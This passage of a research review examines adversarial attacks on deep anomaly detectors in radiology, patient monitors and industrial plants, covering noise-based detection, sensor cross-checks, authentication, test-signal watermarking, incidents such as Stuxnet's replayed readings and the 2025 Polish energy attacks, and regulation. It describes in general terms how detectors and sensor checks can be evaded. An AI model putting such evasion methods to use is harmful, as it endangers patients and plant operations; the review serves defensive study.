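Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging*, use noise to detect attacks rather than resist them. Their program adds a little random noise to a scan and measures how far the diagnosis model's output shifts. An attacker's change is often finely tuned, so noise tends to disrupt it and move the output back towards the true diagnosis. The output for a genuine scan should barely change. The program flags a scan if the shift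 exceeds twice the standard deviation of the shifts for genuine scans.

One defence, which flags altered images, was tested with three networks and four attacks on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. On average it caught 94.8% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. At those rates, a hospital that processed 1,000 scans a day, one of them altered, would get about 30 false alarms a day and at most one correct alarm.

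The test also favoured the detector. Malatyński and Jaworek-Jakowska left out attacks that had failed to change the diagnosis, which is reasonable because those do little harm. When they included these attacks for one network on chest X-rays, the detector caught 86.1% of the total. More seriously, the attacks that worked in steps stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. This leaves an image close to the boundary between two diagnoses, where a little noise can easily push it back. An attacker who continued past the boundary would probably be harder to catch.

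Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that an attack which survives random noise is hard to create. They conclude that nobody can design an adaptive attack against their method, but they did not try to design one. Earlier work gives good reason to doubt this conclusion. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) proposed a similar test, also based on how a network's output changes under noise, and reported catching 99% of altered images with about 1% false positives. Five months later, *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) presented a way to bypass it, using changes that keep their effect after added noise. Most of Han and colleagues' altered ECGs also kept their effect after added noise.

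Many other detectors of altered inputs have failed in the same way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten of them and found that the weakest used a second neural network to spot the alteration. Most of the published claims that Tramèr later examined were also implausibly strong. Randomness makes attacks more difficult. The most effective of the ten defences relied on it and made altered images nearly five times harder to produce on one dataset. The radiology detector may therefore force attackers to make larger changes, some of which a doctor might notice. To find out, researchers would have to attack it with full knowledge of its noise level and threshold, then report how many wrong diagnoses get through and how visible the changes are.

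### Checks outside the model

Other defences do not depend on a learned model of normal data. Researchers have tested them much less often alongside deep detectors, so the examples below use invented numbers to show how they work and their drawbacks.

Physical consistency checks, such as the comparison of three electricity meters described earlier, can work well against false data that break a known physical law. In the Argonne experiments, such data were the easiest to detect. But an attacker who controls all the related sensors can make their readings agree, and a real fault can also trigger the check. In a water tank, for example, a leak makes the level disagree with the flow meters.

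An independent sensor helps if its readings travel by a route the attacker has not reached. Two sensors that measure the same thing will disagree slightly. If each has random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and an alarm sounds when they differ by more than 3, a machine that reports every ten minutes will have about 1,800 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 6 reduces this to about one a year, but an attacker who controls one sensor can then usually hide an error of several standard deviations.

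Authentication protects a reading on its way to the detector. The sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the reading and a running count, and the receiver checks the code. The receiver can detect a changed reading because the code no longer matches, and a replayed message because its count is old. Unlike a statistical test, this causes almost no false alarms except when keys are lost or equipment is faulty. It could stop the kind of attacker assumed in *ROAST* from altering readings on a wireless link. Elnawawy and colleagues note that some health devices use links with weak or no encryption. Authentication would not help against malicious software on the phone that alters the reading after the check, or against someone who warms a temperature sensor by hand.

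Operators can also add a small random test signal to a process and check that it shows up in the readings. *Physical authentication of control systems* (2015) uses this idea to expose counterfeit sensor data. For example, an operator might vary a pump's speed slightly in a secret pattern. The true flow follows this pattern, so its absence from the readings can reveal that an attacker is replaying an old recording.

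A weak test signal takes time to detect. If its effect on the readings is a tenth as large as the ordinary sensor noise, then after n readings the gap between the results expected from genuine and replayed data is about √n/10 standard errors. With 3,600 readings the gap is six standard errors, and a threshold halfway between the two expected results gives false-alarm and missed-replay rates of about 0.1% each. At one reading a second, each test takes an hour, and hourly tests would raise about 12 false alarms a year. Tripling the test signal shortens each test to about seven minutes but disturbs the process three times as much. The method also misses an attacker who adds a constant error to the live reading, because that reading still contains the test signal. Adding a test signal to insulin doses would be hard to justify, because the disturbance could harm the patient.

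Simple limit alarms can catch the extreme readings that an autoencoder may reconstruct perfectly, but they miss false readings that are plausible in a sick patient, such as the heart rates in *ROAST*. Elnawawy and colleagues warn that alarms on single signals can cause many false positives because they ignore how the signals relate. If 50 independent sensors report every ten minutes and their healthy readings follow bell curves, limits at four standard deviations would give about 170 false alarms a year, and limits at five would give one or two. Wide limits are enough here because the learned model can look for subtler changes. If the alarm and the model use the same readings, an attacker who falsifies those readings can deceive both, so a critical limit needs its own sensor and its own connection to the alarm.

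## Incident reports, practitioner surveys and official guidance

Researchers altered the data themselves in the attack experiments on patient monitors and industrial detectors. It is hard to find public evidence that anyone has used an adversarial input to defeat a deep anomaly detector in a working hospital or plant. Intruders have damaged plants, and in one famous case they used false readings to hide the damage, but they didn't need to optimise those readings against a model.

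### Incident databases

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. *Case Studies Page*, a copy of the early list behind ATLAS, has 11 cases. They include evasion of a malware detector, poisoning of Microsoft's Tay chatbot and an attack on facial recognition that used a hijacked camera. No hospital or industrial plant appears in the case titles.

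Some of the cases in ATLAS are also less alarming than they sound. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews examples that ATLAS and other sources describe as "real-world". In some, the system was real but the attackers were academics without malicious intent, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, a real attacker would not have achieved their goal.

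An early list is weak evidence about recent years, and MITRE (2026) has since moved ATLAS to monthly releases and added a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. The malicious attacks that Liaghati (2025) gave as recent examples in *MITRE ATLAS* targeted generative AI and the computers that host AI systems, neither of which is much like a turbine's anomaly detector. ATLAS also relies partly on outside submissions, so it will miss an attack that a plant never recognised or chose not to disclose.

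### The nearest real cases

An intruder with stolen access can switch off a machine without falsifying any readings, let alone optimising them to fool a detector. Most of the real incidents closest to adversarial attacks are of this kind.

| Case | Stolen access | False readings | Readings optimised against a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Yes | Yes, replayed | No |
| Flaw in Contec patient monitors, 2025 | Possible, no known use | Possible, no known use | No known use |
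| Attacks on Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Yes | None described | None described |
| AI-enabled break-ins, late 2026 | Yes | None described | None described |

The Stuxnet malware sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. It recorded readings from normal operation and played them back to the operators during the sabotage, so the process looked healthy. This was a real attack that used replay, the method that worked so well in the water-system experiments when the attacker controlled every signal. Stuxnet predates modern deep detectors, so it doesn't show how well one would have performed.

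The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that measures a patient's ECG, blood pressure, oxygen level and other vital signs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency analysed three versions of its software and reported in *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) that all three try to contact a fixed internet address that belongs to a university instead of the manufacturer. The monitor can download files from that address and overwrite its own programs, without checking the files or recording what changed. In a test on a simulated network, the monitor also began sending an invented patient's data to the address.

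The FDA warned in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) that an intruder could use flaws in the monitors to take them over and corrupt their data, and could do this to every vulnerable monitor on a hospital network at once. The intruder could presumably then send a central anomaly detector any readings they liked, including replayed readings from when the patient was healthy. The FDA knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths connected with the flaws.

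Experts disagree about whether anyone put the function there on purpose. CISA thought it very unlikely that the function was meant for installing updates, because it doesn't track versions or check that files are genuine. The security company Claroty also examined the software and concluded in *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* that the function is most likely an insecure design, not a backdoor. The monitors are exposed in either case, but the answer affects how far a hospital should trust the manufacturer.

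The flaw was hard to fix. In a version from December 2024, Contec had removed a command that turned on the network connection, but the suspect function turned the connection back on. The patch released in July 2025 removes networking, so staff can read the vital signs only at the bedside. This blocks remote attackers but also stops the readings from reaching a central detector. The FDA also advised staff to check whether the displayed vital signs match the patient's physical state, which doesn't depend on any software.

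### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, compares the attacks to arson.

At the farms, the attackers entered through internet-facing devices that did not require a second proof of identity. They then used factory-default passwords to log in to controllers, which they disabled by loading corrupted software or deleting files. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies lost contact with them. At the heat plant, security software detected and blocked a program designed to destroy data.

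A detector that relied on the disabled controllers would have had no readings to score. A monitoring system should therefore raise an alarm when data stop arriving, which doesn't require a deep model.

The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior Polish minister as saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, but CERT Polska found that the power system would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. In July 2026 the UK and the European Union attributed the attack on the grid to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

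CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) disclosed another attack on the same day as the December incident, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers had moved from a wind farm into a private mobile-data network that grid companies use to communicate with energy sites. There they found one of the plant's controllers, which still had its default password. They explored the plant's network for several days, then stopped and password-locked the controllers that ran a steam turbine and a water-treatment system. Customers did not lose heat or electricity.

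Maintenance work was under way, so staff at the plant thought a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that investigators suspected an attack because they knew about the other attacks. The analysis took more than three months. The attackers had wrecked the controller they had used to get in, and the staff had unknowingly deleted other evidence when they reset the plant's equipment to get it running again. Investigators could recover login records from a mobile router at the wind farm only because its older software kept them after a reset.

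An anomaly detector would probably have added little at this plant, because a stopped turbine is obvious. The difficulty was finding out why it had stopped, and a high reconstruction error does not show whether the cause was sabotage or a contractor's mistake. A detector monitoring the plant's network traffic might have been more useful, since the attackers scanned the network eight days before the shutdown.

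### AI-enabled break-ins

AI is also making break-ins faster. The FBI notice *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (5 December 2026) describes campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that the FBI uses the term "super intelligence" for AI under a presidential order. The attackers use AI agents to automate much of the work, from studying a target to stealing its data. Signs of an agent include very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords.

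Skinner also reports that CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. The FBI does not describe anyone deceiving an AI detector, but most attacks on sensor data begin with access to a network, and these tools make that access easier to gain.

The FBI recommends that organisations isolate affected systems automatically, because people react too slowly. This is sensible for an office network, but in a plant or hospital, an attacker who could trigger false alarms might use it to shut down an important system.

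### Whether real attackers compute gradients

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry published the position paper "Real attackers don't compute gradients". They could not identify any attacker who had used gradients to craft a real attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors and gives several reasons. A real attacker can't see a deployed model's gradients and usually can't submit inputs to test it. The features that such a detector measures also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model.

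Most of these reasons apply to detectors in hospitals and plants too. But an intruder inside the network may be able to record normal readings, and the black-box attacker in the tests by Erba and colleagues needed little more. The intruders at the smaller Polish heat plant had access for 11 days and reached its supervisory system. They might have had time to prepare false readings, but intruders who want to stop a turbine at once have little reason to disguise its condition.

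*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical* also argues that evasion is especially difficult against models that keep changing. Retraining gave some protection in the SWaT experiments, but it gives attackers an opportunity to poison the training data.

A survey of practitioners partly supports the argument. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares the attacks that researchers study with the answers of 271 people who work with AI in industry. All the main types of attack were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than they usually would. This is a reason to give black-box results more weight than white-box ones. Such a survey can show what is exposed, but it misses attacks that respondents haven't noticed.

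*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. Some are easier, and in Poland default passwords were enough. CERT Polska surveyed organisations that use similar mobile-data networks and found that the setting that had let the attackers move between sites was common. Most operators would gain more from fixing that setting than from making a detector resistant to gradient-based attacks.

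### What a lack of reports can show

Those who take adversarial inputs more seriously can reply that successful attacks may go unrecognised. If an attacker keeps a failing machine's anomaly score below the threshold, the records look the same as they would for an ordinary missed fault. Hospitals have the same problem, since the device reports that Mitra and colleagues collected did not establish causes.

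Suppose that n attacks have taken place and that each has an independent chance d of ending up in a public report. The chance of seeing no reports at all is then

(1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 5%, the chance of no reports is 36% after 20 attacks but almost zero after 200. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that no attacks have happened, but much stronger evidence that they are uncommon. This conclusion depends on d, which nobody knows. If d were only 0.1%, there would still be an 82% chance of no reports after 200 attacks.

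The shutdown of the smaller Polish heat plant suggests that d can be low for sabotage in general. Without the other attacks that day, it might have stayed on record as a contractor's error. But that attack involved stolen access, so it does not show that adversarial inputs are also going unnoticed.

Another reply is that attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep whichever works best. AI agents could make this trial and error much easier. But it only works with feedback, and an intruder in a plant often can't see whether the detector has raised an alarm. Each failed attempt also risks exposure.

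The argument about gradients is therefore better evidence against white-box attacks than against deception in general. It does not apply to replay, the only form of false reading that attackers are known to have used in the cases above.

### Guidance for industrial systems

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the FBI and Australia's cyber agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance covers predictive maintenance and anomaly detection as well as language models, which the agencies say "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in plants.

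The agencies warn that someone could manipulate a model, its data or its software to cause wrong results or bypass safety measures. They advise operators to use ATLAS to plan for attacks, including adversarial inputs and data poisoning, and to have specialists test the system by attacking it. They do not specify which manipulations a detector should withstand or how much recall it may lose, so an operator could follow the advice by running a weak test that any detector would pass.

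The agencies also warn about drift, the loss of accuracy when a plant changes and its old training data no longer describe it. They advise monitoring the model, continually updating it with new data and validating it in a simulated environment before use. They also recommend protecting training data against poisoning, but don't explain how to tell slow poisoning from genuine drift, although the two may look the same in the readings.

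They advise operators to understand "how the false positives compare to the base rate of true positives", the comparison that Axelsson made in 2000 and that many of the studies described earlier omit. They also note that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

In a fictional example of how an operator might apply the advice, a company wants a model that detects failures of an industrial generator 30 days in advance and cuts downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. False alarms must be "rare", but the example gives no number, and even at a rate of 0.1% they can far outnumber real faults. Thirty days is also ambitious, because PCA seldom gave any early warning in the wind-turbine tests by Liu, Chen and Wang. The only risk listed is that the company might replace equipment too early, although missing a failure could be worse.

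The agencies advise operators to plan for the model being wrong. Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poor the model's results must be before they switch. Staff should know how to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. The agencies also worry that people who rely on AI will lose the skills to run equipment without it.

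They prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a way back in. An intruder who took over the detector could then silence it or cause false alarms, but could not use it to operate a pump. These designs do not protect the detector from readings falsified before they leave the plant.

The agencies recommend recording the model's inputs and outputs, which would help investigators look for false readings after a failure. The Polish attackers erased records wherever they could, so an operator should keep copies where an intruder in the plant cannot reach them. The agencies also advise operators to consider whether an established method would meet their needs before they adopt AI. This is good advice even without the risk of an attack, because simple detectors often matched deep ones in the benchmark tests.

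### Medical, European and nuclear rules

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is also voluntary. It gives regulators and engineers a common vocabulary for attacks such as evasion and poisoning, but sets no standard that a detector has to meet.

Since 2023, US law has required makers of new medical devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan to the FDA for finding and fixing security flaws. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider. FDA guidance is a recommendation rather than a legal requirement, and drafts can change after public comment.

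Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. For systems that continue to learn in use, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, a problem similar to the one Balcarcel and colleagues described in intensive care. The article does not set a minimum recall or a maximum false-alarm rate.

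Many AI-based medical devices count as high-risk, as do safety components in the supply of electricity, heating, gas and water, but a detector that only helps a wind-farm owner schedule repairs may not. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

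The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has mainly published plans and studies on AI. Its strategy for 2023 to 2027 aims to prepare its staff to review AI systems, and it distinguishes levels of autonomy, from tools that help a person decide to machines that act alone. A detector that only raises alarms would be near the lower end. But operators could come to rely on it, and a fault it missed might then go unnoticed for longer than if they had never installed it.
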